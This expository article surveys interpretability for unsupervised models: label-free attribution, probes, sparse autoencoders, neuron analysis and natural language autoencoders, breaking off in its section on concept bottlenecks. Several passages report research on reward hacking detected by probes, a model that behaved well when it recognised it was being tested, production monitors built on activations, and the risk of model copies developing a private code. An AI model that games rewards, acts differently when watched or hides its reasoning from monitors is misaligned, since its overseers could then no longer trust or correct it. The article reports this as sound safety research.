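# Explaining a model after training or building interpretability in: concept bottlenecks and disentangled representations for unsupervised models

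## What there is to explain in a model trained without labels

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a machine-learning model computes. Researchers developed most of its methods for models that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs with the object named or patient records with the outcome filled in. Many current models, including language models and the image encoders that other systems build on, learn from raw data without labels. Such an unsupervised model turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. Researchers can study the model after training, or they can change the training so that some of the numbers have understandable meanings from the start. They disagree about which approach works better.

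### Outputs with names and outputs without

A supervised model learns from inputs paired with right answers, called labels. One example is PREDICT Prostate, a risk calculator for men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer that has not spread. Thurtle, Greenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Individual prognosis at diagnosis in nonmetastatic prostate cancer*, built it from the records of 10,089 men in eastern England, 3,829 of whom died during follow-up. Its inputs include age, a blood marker, the grade and stage of the tumour, and treatment, and its outputs are estimates of survival at 10 and 15 years. Those outputs had names before training began, because the labels were recorded deaths.

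When a model's output is named, a user can sensibly ask why the model produced it. For example, a man's estimated risk may be high partly because his tumour is in the highest of five grade groups, which carries 3.93 times the hazard of the lowest. For more complicated models, feature-importance methods answer the question by scoring how much each input contributed to an output. On an image, the scores form a saliency map. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use an idealised prostate cancer predictor with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A user can ask for an explanation of either output, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of treatment.

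Google's Path Foundation is an encoder, a network that maps an input to a representation. It takes a 224-by-224-pixel patch of a microscope image of tissue and returns 384 numbers. Google trained it on 60 million patches without labels, and warns that it makes no prediction or diagnosis on its own. Users train a small classifier on the numbers from their own labelled slides, or compare the numbers to find similar images. A pathologist who asks why the seventeenth number is 0.8 can't get a useful answer, because nobody knows what that number measures.

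Standard feature-importance methods run into this problem too. They score each feature of an input x with respect to one chosen component j of the model's output f(x). For a classifier, j is the correct class or the class with the highest predicted probability. For an encoder, as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out, there is no principled way to choose j. With 384 output components, one could run the method 384 times and get 384 saliency maps, each explaining a quantity without a name. Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative, label-free feature importance, combines the whole representation into a single number and explains that number. However, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) proves that when a model's output is rescaled to a fixed length, any single-number summary of it has points at which the summary registers no change.

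Methods that score training examples instead of input features have a related problem. Some of them estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training example were left out, and in a supervised model that error is measured against a label.

The numbers a model learns can be meaningful even when nobody has named them. Google publishes a satellite dataset that gives every ten-metre square of land 64 numbers, in bands labelled A00 to A63. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind it, which was not trained entirely without labels, since its training targets include some existing land-cover maps. Google tells users that the bands "are not independently interpretable", but *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) reports that some of them specialise in particular kinds of land cover, and that between 2 and 12 bands, depending on the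 kind, are enough to reach 98% of the baseline classification performance. Finding this structure required named land-cover classes to compare the bands against.

### A small world of shapes

In a toy dataset, each picture shows one coloured square on a black background, drawn by a program from four numbers: horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. These are the generative factors, the underlying properties that vary to produce different pictures. The dataset resembles dSprites, a standard collection of drawn shapes that Crabbé and van der Schaar used in some of their experiments, but adds colour. During training, a model receives only the pixels, not the four numbers. Photographs and text presumably have generative factors too, but nobody has a complete list of them.

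A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "red" or "large". Concepts and generative factors overlap but don't match one to one. Size is a factor that varies smoothly, and "large" is a range of sizes that somebody has named. "Touching the edge of the frame" is a concept that depends on both position and size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a concept inside a model as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a human-readable description of what the variable represents. A freely trained model has many such variables but doesn't come with descriptions of them.

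Suppose an encoder turns each picture into four numbers, its latent units. In a disentangled representation, each unit responds to only one factor, such as size or colour. Another encoder could just as well store size plus horizontal position in the first unit and size minus horizontal position in the second. Half the sum of those two units is the size, and half their difference is the position, so both encoders carry the same information, but only the disentangled one has units that a person could name.

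The squares also show why knowing which pixels affect a unit may not be enough to tell what the unit does. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that position and size can both be read from the edges of a shape, so two units that track different factors can have similar saliency maps.

### Three ways to learn without labels

Most of the models discussed here are self-supervised, meaning that their training targets come from the data itself. Human labels are used only later, when someone trains another model on the representation for a particular task. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) makes the distinction this way. These models are attractive because they are general. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large self-supervised image encoder, argues that the encoder's features suit many tasks because they are not biased towards any one.

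An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps the input to a representation, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from it. Training reduces the difference between the input and the reconstruction, often measured as the average squared difference between pixels. If the representation is small, it has to hold the information the decoder needs, and four numbers are enough for the squares. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the task harder by hiding a random 75% of each photograph and training the model to fill in the missing pixels. They hid so much because a small gap can be filled in from its surroundings without recognizing the objects in the picture. After training, they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder for recognition. With further training on labels, their best model correctly classified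 87.8% of test images on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Work on disentanglement relies heavily on a probabilistic variant, the variational autoencoder.

Contrastive learning does without reconstruction. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of N images and make two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. They then train the network so that two copies of one image land close together and copies of different images land far apart. For copies i and j of the same image the loss is

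loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, the sum runs over all 2N − 1 copies k other than i, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The similarities come from a small extra network on top of the encoder, which Chen and colleagues discard after training. A simple linear classifier fitted to the remaining representation, with the encoder itself left untouched, reached 76.5% on ImageNet.

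The choice of alterations affects what the representation contains. Crops of one photograph tend to share its colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little else. Chen and colleagues found that adding colour distortion was critical. With the squares, though, colour is one of the four factors, and the representation could lose it if the objective treats a red square and its blue copy as the same picture, because the network then gets no reward for keeping colour.

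Contrastive encoders are widely used. In document search, they are trained on pairs of a query and a relevant passage, then rank passages by similarity to the query (*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, 2026). OpenAI's CLIP and Google DeepMind's SigLIP match images with text, and encoders trained this way serve as the vision component of language models that accept images (*Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model*, 2026).

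Most language models learn by predicting the next token. The model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. That token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it. At each position the model computes a hidden state, a vector that summarises the token and its context, and scores each candidate by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that candidate's vector. People use the predictions to generate text one token at a time, and can train small classifiers on the hidden states.

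Each output of a language model is a named token, so a feature-importance method can explain why "Paris" scored highly. But much of what people want to know about a language model concerns its hidden states, which are unlabeled. For example, they may want to know whether the model represents a passage as sarcastic or as legal writing, and neither property corresponds to a single token.

### Explanation after training, built-in structure and faithfulness

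A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model without having influenced its training. Built-in interpretability is structure that the architecture or training objective imposes for people to read. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly distinguishes analysing an existing model from designing one. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the readable parts count as built in if the model computes its output through them, so that changing them directly changes the output.

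An autoencoder for images of coloured squares can be explained after training or built to be interpretable. In the first case, a researcher trains it freely and then fits a probe, a small classifier that predicts "red" from the latent units. Removing the probe doesn't change what the decoder draws. In the second case, the researcher trains the encoder to output a score for "red" that the decoder has to use, so changing the score changes the colour of the drawing. Whether the readable structure shaped the training is a safer way to distinguish the two approaches than whether editing it changes the output, because a researcher can also find a direction inside a freely trained model and edit it to change the output.

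Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose a classifier sorts the squares into large and small using the encoder's representation. A probe may predict colour from that representation without error even though the classifier does not use colour. It would then be wrong to conclude from the probe that the classifier relies on colour.

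To check whether a model uses something, we change it and observe the output. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for this test, agreement and validity. For agreement, the explanation must predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. If it attributes two points of a score to colour, neutralising colour should lower the score by about two points. For validity, the change must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. If we cut a grey hole in a picture of a square, the model may respond more to the strangeness of the hole than to the loss of the pixels.

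The validity condition is stricter than ordinary usage, and many post-hoc methods fail it almost by definition. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretability into its language models. An older, looser definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg requires only that an explanation reflect the model's actual reasoning. Neither agreement nor validity guarantees that a unit is labeled with the right word, which Madsen and colleagues treat as a separate, semantic requirement.

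### Three courses and two costs

One option is to train the model without interpretability constraints and explain it afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person or another model examines the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and names the direction after what they have in common. Researchers apply this to single neurons and to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the squares example, someone would look at the pictures that activate the third unit most strongly and notice that all of them are red.

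Another approach is to train the model on named concepts. A concept bottleneck model has to compute its output from a layer of concept scores. People label the images with concepts such as "red", "large" or "on the left", then train the encoder to predict those scores and the decoder to generate images from them.

The remaining approach changes the training objective to encourage disentanglement, but it doesn't name the units. If it works, a person can increase one unit's value, see the square grow, and name the unit "size".

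The approaches differ in how many labels they need, which matters because saving labels is much of the reason for training without them. Labels can take years to collect, and the outcomes recorded by Thurtle and colleagues had a median follow-up of 9.8 years. Brown and colleagues built their satellite model because ground measurements are scarce, and tested it with as few as one labelled example per class. A standard concept bottleneck brings back the need for labels, since it requires them for every concept on its list. The other two approaches need fewer labels, but rarely none. A probe learns from labelled examples, and someone has to inspect a disentangled unit and name it.

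Building interpretability in can also reduce a model's performance. Gao and colleagues use "alignment tax" for the performance a model may lose when its representation has to follow human concepts, and they note that a strict bottleneck can discard information missing from the concept list. A decoder given only "red, large, on the left" cannot reproduce the square's exact position. Encouraging disentanglement also constrains the representation and may reduce accuracy in the same way. Explaining a model after training doesn't change the model, so its performance doesn't suffer, but there are doubts about this approach, mostly about whether the explanations are faithful.

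Post-hoc explanation and built-in interpretability can be combined. Gao and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to test models with built-in structure, and using post-hoc findings to decide what to build in. They cite CoCoMix, a method that trains a language model to predict both the next token and concepts drawn from a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder for the squares could have one unit trained on the label "red" and three more trained to separate whatever variation remains. A researcher could then inspect those three after training.

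## The case for explaining a model after training

Developers who leave interpretability until after training can choose whatever architecture and objective work best. A model trained only to predict the next token or fill in missing pixels uses all of its capacity for that task rather than for being readable.

Post-hoc methods also work on models that already exist. Retraining a large language model around a list of concepts is expensive, and most people who want to study one had no say in its training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that had not been built to be interpretable. These models had gone through "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of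 removing it.

Probably the best argument for explaining a model after training is that nobody has to decide in advance which concepts matter. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into text. The translations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. It's hard to imagine anyone including the user's hidden native language in a list of concepts chosen before training.

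A freely trained representation has no named units, so post-hoc methods have to explain it in other ways. Some trace it back to the input or the training data, and others look for concepts inside it.

### One number for the whole representation

Label-free feature importance starts from an idea about classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest making a saliency map for every class, not just the most probable one, then weighting each map by the predicted probability of its class and adding the maps together. Most feature importance methods are linear in the model, meaning that the scores for a sum of outputs equal the sum of the scores for each output. So one can add up the weighted outputs first and run the method once instead of once per class.

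The same shortcut works for an encoder if the units' own values serve as the weights. To explain the representation of an input x, Crabbé and van der Schaar define an auxiliary function

g_x(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = Σ_j f_j(x) · f_j(x′)

where f is the encoder, f_j is its j-th unit and x′ stands for any input. The vector f(x) stays fixed and only x′ varies. The function returns one number, which is large when the representation of x′ points the same way as the representation of x. An ordinary feature-importance method can then score how much each feature of x contributes to that number. Nobody has to choose a unit, because every unit counts in proportion to its value at x, and a unit whose value is zero doesn't count at all.

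Take an encoder with two input features and two units, f(x) = (2x₁, x₁ + x₂), and the input x = (1, 1). The representation is (2, 2), so

g_x(x′) = 2 · 2x₁′ + 2 · (x₁′ + x₂′) = 6x₁′ + 2x₂′

Importance scores compare the input with a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", here (0, 0). Raising the first feature from 0 to 1 adds 6 to g_x, and raising the second adds 2, so the importances are 6 and 2. They sum to 8, the squared length of the representation (2² + 2²).

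The sum comes out this way whenever the underlying method has a property called completeness, which means that its scores add up to the output minus a constant set by the baseline. Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the input, is one such method. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the label-free scores b_i then satisfy

Σ_i b_i = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

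where b₀ is the baseline constant, zero in the example. Completeness guarantees that no part of the squared length goes unassigned. It doesn't guarantee that each feature gets the right share, since scores of 4 and 4 would also sum to 8.

The scores also stay the same if we rotate the representation. Rotating the two units of the example by 45 degrees gives new units (3x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. At the input (1, 1) their values are 2√2 and 0 instead of 2 and 2, but g_x is still 6x₁′ + 2x₂′. An explanation of the first unit alone would change, because that unit used to depend only on x₁ and now depends on both features. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the label-free scores stay the same under every rotation, reflection and reordering of the units. This invariance is sensible when the units have no assigned meanings, but it also means that the scores can't distinguish a representation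 with one factor per unit from a rotated version in which every unit mixes several factors.

Methods that use only the slope at x fail for encoders whose outputs always have the same length. If that length is one, g_x is the cosine similarity between two representations and reaches its maximum at x. The slope at a maximum is zero, so these methods give every pixel a score of zero. *Attribution Through the Decoder* gives the general result for fixed-length outputs. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem in most cases because it also uses slopes from the rest of the path.

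### Explaining a representation by its training examples

Instead of asking which pixels mattered, one can ask which training examples did. Loss-based methods are the ones that estimate the effect of leaving an example out. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so influence functions approximate the change in the error on a test input x from derivatives:

change in L(x) ≈ (1/N) ⟨∇L(x), H⁻¹ ∇L(xₙ)⟩

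Here L is the training loss, N is the number of training examples, ∇L is the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A positive value means that removing xₙ from the training data would raise the error on x. A related method, TracIn, adds up how closely the gradients for x and xₙ agree across copies of the model saved at different points in training.

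An autoencoder's reconstruction error can replace an error measured against labels, but it also depends on the decoder, which people usually throw away. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore keep only the derivatives with respect to the encoder's parameters. They found no obvious way to extend the approach to contrastive learning, where the loss for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

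Representation-based methods don't use the loss. The simplest finds the training examples whose representations are nearest to f(x), the representation of x. Another, SimplEx, approximates f(x) as closely as possible with a mixture of training representations, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. These methods need no changes for an unsupervised model, they work for contrastive encoders, and rotating the representation doesn't affect them. But they measure resemblance rather than influence. A picture of a red square would be a close neighbour of a similar picture even if the encoder hadn't trained on it.

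Some kinds of explanation don't carry over to unsupervised models at all. For example, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction, but an encoder on its own makes no prediction.

### Experiments on digits, heartbeats and photographs

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested both kinds of score on an autoencoder that removes noise from MNIST's handwritten digits, an autoencoder that reconstructs heartbeat recordings from ECG5000, and a contrastive network of the type Chen and colleagues introduced, trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs.

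The feature-importance test replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. Masking the few most important features moved it sharply, and masking more moved it more slowly. The shifts were significantly larger than those from masking features at random. Integrated Gradients did best on all three models. Random masking is easy to beat, though, particularly for digits, where most pixels are background. The test also feeds the encoder inputs with pieces missing, which Madsen and colleagues would accept only if training had prepared the model for them.

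To test the example-importance scores, they scored 1,000 training examples against each of 1,000 test inputs and then compared their class labels, which had not been used to train the models. The most important examples shared the test input's class far more often than the least important ones. Representation-based methods usually beat loss-based ones. This shows that the encoders had learned to group inputs at least roughly by class, and that the scores reflect this grouping. It doesn't show that removing a high-scoring example would have changed the representation.

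The methods become more useful when we learn something new from them. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained separate MNIST encoders to reconstruct a digit, remove noise from it, and fill in a missing part. They also trained a classifier with labels. For each pair of encoders, they computed the correlation between their saliency maps and between their example scores, averaged over five runs.

| Pair of encoders | Saliency maps | Example importance |
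|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and noise removal | .39 | .10 |
| Reconstruction and filling in | .31 | .11 |
| Noise removal and filling in | .32 | .12 |
| Reconstruction and classification | .44 | .07 |
| Noise removal and classification | .40 | .06 |
| Filling in and classification | .32 | .07 |

The saliency correlations, from .31 to .44, are about as high as the correlations between where two people look in the same picture. The example correlations, from .06 to .12, are weak. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders trained on different tasks are not interchangeable, even when the data are the same. Adding labels changed the saliency maps no more than switching from one unsupervised task to another did. Labels did affect example importance, probably because the classifier groups digits by a category that isn't used to train the autoencoders.

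It is less clear how much of this disagreement comes from the tasks. Two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting points would also disagree somewhat, and the comparison needs that figure as a baseline. Individual cases do suggest that the task matters. For one ambiguous digit, only the classifier retrieved a training example of the right class. The reconstruction encoder gave less weight to the crucial clue, a loop at the bottom of the digit.

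### Probes and concept vectors

None of this shows whether the encoder represents "loop" as a concept. A saliency map marks pixels, and a person still has to guess what the pixels have in common.

Probes address this directly if someone already has a concept in mind. A probe for "red" in the coloured squares is usually a linear classifier, which estimates the probability of "red" as σ(w · h + b), where h is the representation, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might itself compute the concept from information scattered across the representation.

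In 2017, Been Kim and colleagues extended this idea with concept activation vectors. They fit a linear classifier in the same way and take the vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the examples that have the concept. The dot product of v with the gradient of a model output y then measures how quickly y rises as the activation moves along v. If moving towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for most pictures of zebras, the model is sensitive to stripes. An encoder trained without labels has no "zebra" score, so the user has to supply an output, such as the score from a classifier trained on top of the encoder.

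Both methods need labelled examples of each concept, though usually far fewer than it would take to train the model. The examples must be well chosen. If every red square in the labelled set is also large, the probe may learn size instead without anyone noticing. Most probes also return only a number or a single token. *LatentQA* describes an attempt to relax this limit by training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. No natural dataset pairs activations with descriptions, so the researchers had to generate one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that such methods can be trained only on cases where researchers can tell what the activations contain, and must generalise from those to other cases.

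Probes are nonetheless popular for monitoring, where people know what they want to catch. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model runs.

### Sparse autoencoders

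Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts without listing them in advance. It rewrites a model's activations as combinations of entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction called a feature, which researchers hope will correspond to something a person can recognise.

In early studies, many neurons, the individual units inside a network, responded to things that seemed to have nothing in common, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and that these directions overlap. If that is right, we won't learn much by studying neurons one at a time, and we need to recover the directions.

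For an activation h, a basic sparse autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z holds one coefficient for each feature, and the columns of W_d are the features' directions. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of active features. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

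To see what the penalty does, suppose a model of the coloured squares has two neurons but three concepts, with "red", "large" and "left" pointing in directions 120 degrees apart. Let "red" be (1, 0). The three directions add up to zero, so the activation (2, 0) equals 2 times "red", but it also equals 3 times "red" plus "large" plus "left". The coefficients sum to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first, which is the one we want if the picture shows a red square that is neither large nor on the left. The penalty also pulls the coefficient slightly below 2; with λ = 0.2, the best value is 1.9. Partly for this reason, some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

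No step requires labels, but the resulting features have no names, so someone has to name them from the inputs that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to describe by hand, and presents a pipeline that uses language models to write descriptions and then scores them. One common way to score a description is to give it to a second model and test whether that model can predict which new passages activate the feature.

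Explaining a model after training leaves human judgement until the end, when people only have to recognise concepts that have already been found. It is harder to tell whether the model itself uses those concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the dictionaries of concepts have gaps that are hard to predict. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different features, and replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions usually makes the model worse.

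### A second look at neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can do different things. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure.

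Cammarata thinks that most of what looked like superposition was a neuron's job branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron mixed two unrelated things. He admits that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one calls a single job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, short descriptions fit them, and their behaviour is predictable.

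Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by a different route. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the inputs that make the neuron fire. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", which the automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

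Shone and Dunlap use a Jacobian lens to read a neuron's output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how a small change in one set of numbers affects another. The lens averages many of these tables to estimate which concepts a direction in the middle of the model stands for. It uses the model's output tokens as names for the concepts, so it needs no labelled examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) described a version that groups similar activations, discards groups with poor readings, and more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

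If these findings hold up, they strengthen the case for post-hoc explanation, since the units of a freely trained model would be readable without a second network to untangle them. They may also support building interpretability in. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret, but that architectural improvements raised the share to 99% or more without any change in model size or training data. The designers of those improvements wanted deep layers to learn better and got readable neurons by accident, so someone could presumably choose an architecture for its readability. Labels are also still useful, since Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

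### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The standard objection to probes is that they show that a model contains some information without showing that the model uses it. For example, a probe may be able to read the colour of squares from the activations of a classifier that sorts them only by size. Sparse autoencoders are open to the same objection, because they are trained to reconstruct an activation whether or not the rest of the model uses all of it.

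Defenders of post-hoc methods accept this and reply that researchers can test whether a model uses what they have found inside it by changing it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a fairly clean example. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Using features from a learned dictionary, they traced the drop to an interaction between features that detect harm and features associated with refusal, which made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

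The intervention shows that the refusal feature affects the answer, whereas a probe could have shown only that the model represented the harmful intent. Seven percentage points remain unexplained, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. The experiment also does not establish whether "refusal" is the best name for what the feature does.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, from safety testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%, so the model's good behaviour depended partly on that direction. Experiments like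 this need a comparison with subtracting unrelated directions of the same size, since any large disturbance may change how a model behaves.

Causal tests answer the objection for only one concept at a time, and a dictionary may have millions of features, each needing its own test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 offers some help by reporting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour. The evidence needed also depends on what the explanation is for. A reliable sign of cheating can be useful for a monitor that raises an alarm even if it plays no part in causing the cheating, but somebody who wants to know why the model cheated needs the cause.

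### From complete accounts to useful readings

For years, the most ambitious proponents of post-hoc explanation believed that researchers would eventually reverse-engineer a trained network completely. The two best-known teams working towards this have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability, in which they pick practical safety problems and measure progress on those.

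Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

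Translating activations into text has gone better. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which found the idea about the Russian speaker, consist of two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes, so the researchers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. Training rewards the first copy for such descriptions and leaves the original model unchanged.

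The descriptions recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, but this figure doesn't measure how many of their statements are true. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to the content, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and penalise the copy that writes the descriptions for drifting too far. The method needs no human labels, but it relies on a language model to set the standard for a good summary.

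The descriptions contain errors. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also ran a causal test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

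That can be enough for auditing. The tool detects apparent suspicion of being tested more often in actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often after researchers make the tests more realistic, as one would expect if its readings tracked something real. Automated auditors using it were also better than the alternatives at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

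According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

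## The case for training a model on named concepts

An explanation produced after training is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it must be wrong on some inputs, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions in criminal justice and medicine, Rudin wants models that people can understand directly, and she disputes the common belief that these are less accurate.

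An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still describe it wrongly. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. A simple model built to mimic one of them could use race and still reproduce most of its predictions. A judge reading that explanation would think a man was rated high-risk because he is black, when the original model never received his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.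 She would call such mimics "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The claim that every explanation must be wrong seems too strong, because an incomplete explanation can be true. "Raising this unit makes the drawn square larger" may be true of an autoencoder even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. The recidivism example is harder to answer, because the mimic's explanation is false and its accurate predictions make the error hard to notice.

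Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that an imperfect account can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) point out that we rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgments. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with saliency maps. The maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made people and AI perform worse together, and they say we need to learn more about when explanations help.

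Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar argument about science, where researchers can test an explanation against the world. In one study of pancreas tissue, explanations of a trained model drew attention to the fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were closer to the islets in people with type 2 diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass. That finding would hold even if the explanation had misdescribed the model, but it's less helpful to someone who needs to know what the model does.

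*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats Rudin's argument but concedes that explanations of opaque models are sometimes useful, for example when they show that a network misclassified an object because it relied on the wrong part of the image. Rudin still objects that nothing guarantees a link between the explanation and the computation. Training a model on named concepts provides such a link, because the concepts become a step in computing the output.

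### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that ordinary neural networks had overtaken in accuracy. A concept bottleneck model computes its output as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is an input, such as a knee x-ray. The function g turns the x-ray into k numbers, one for each concept on a list that people wrote in advance, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The function f turns those numbers into the output, such as the severity of arthritis, and receives nothing else. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and train each unit to match one concept.

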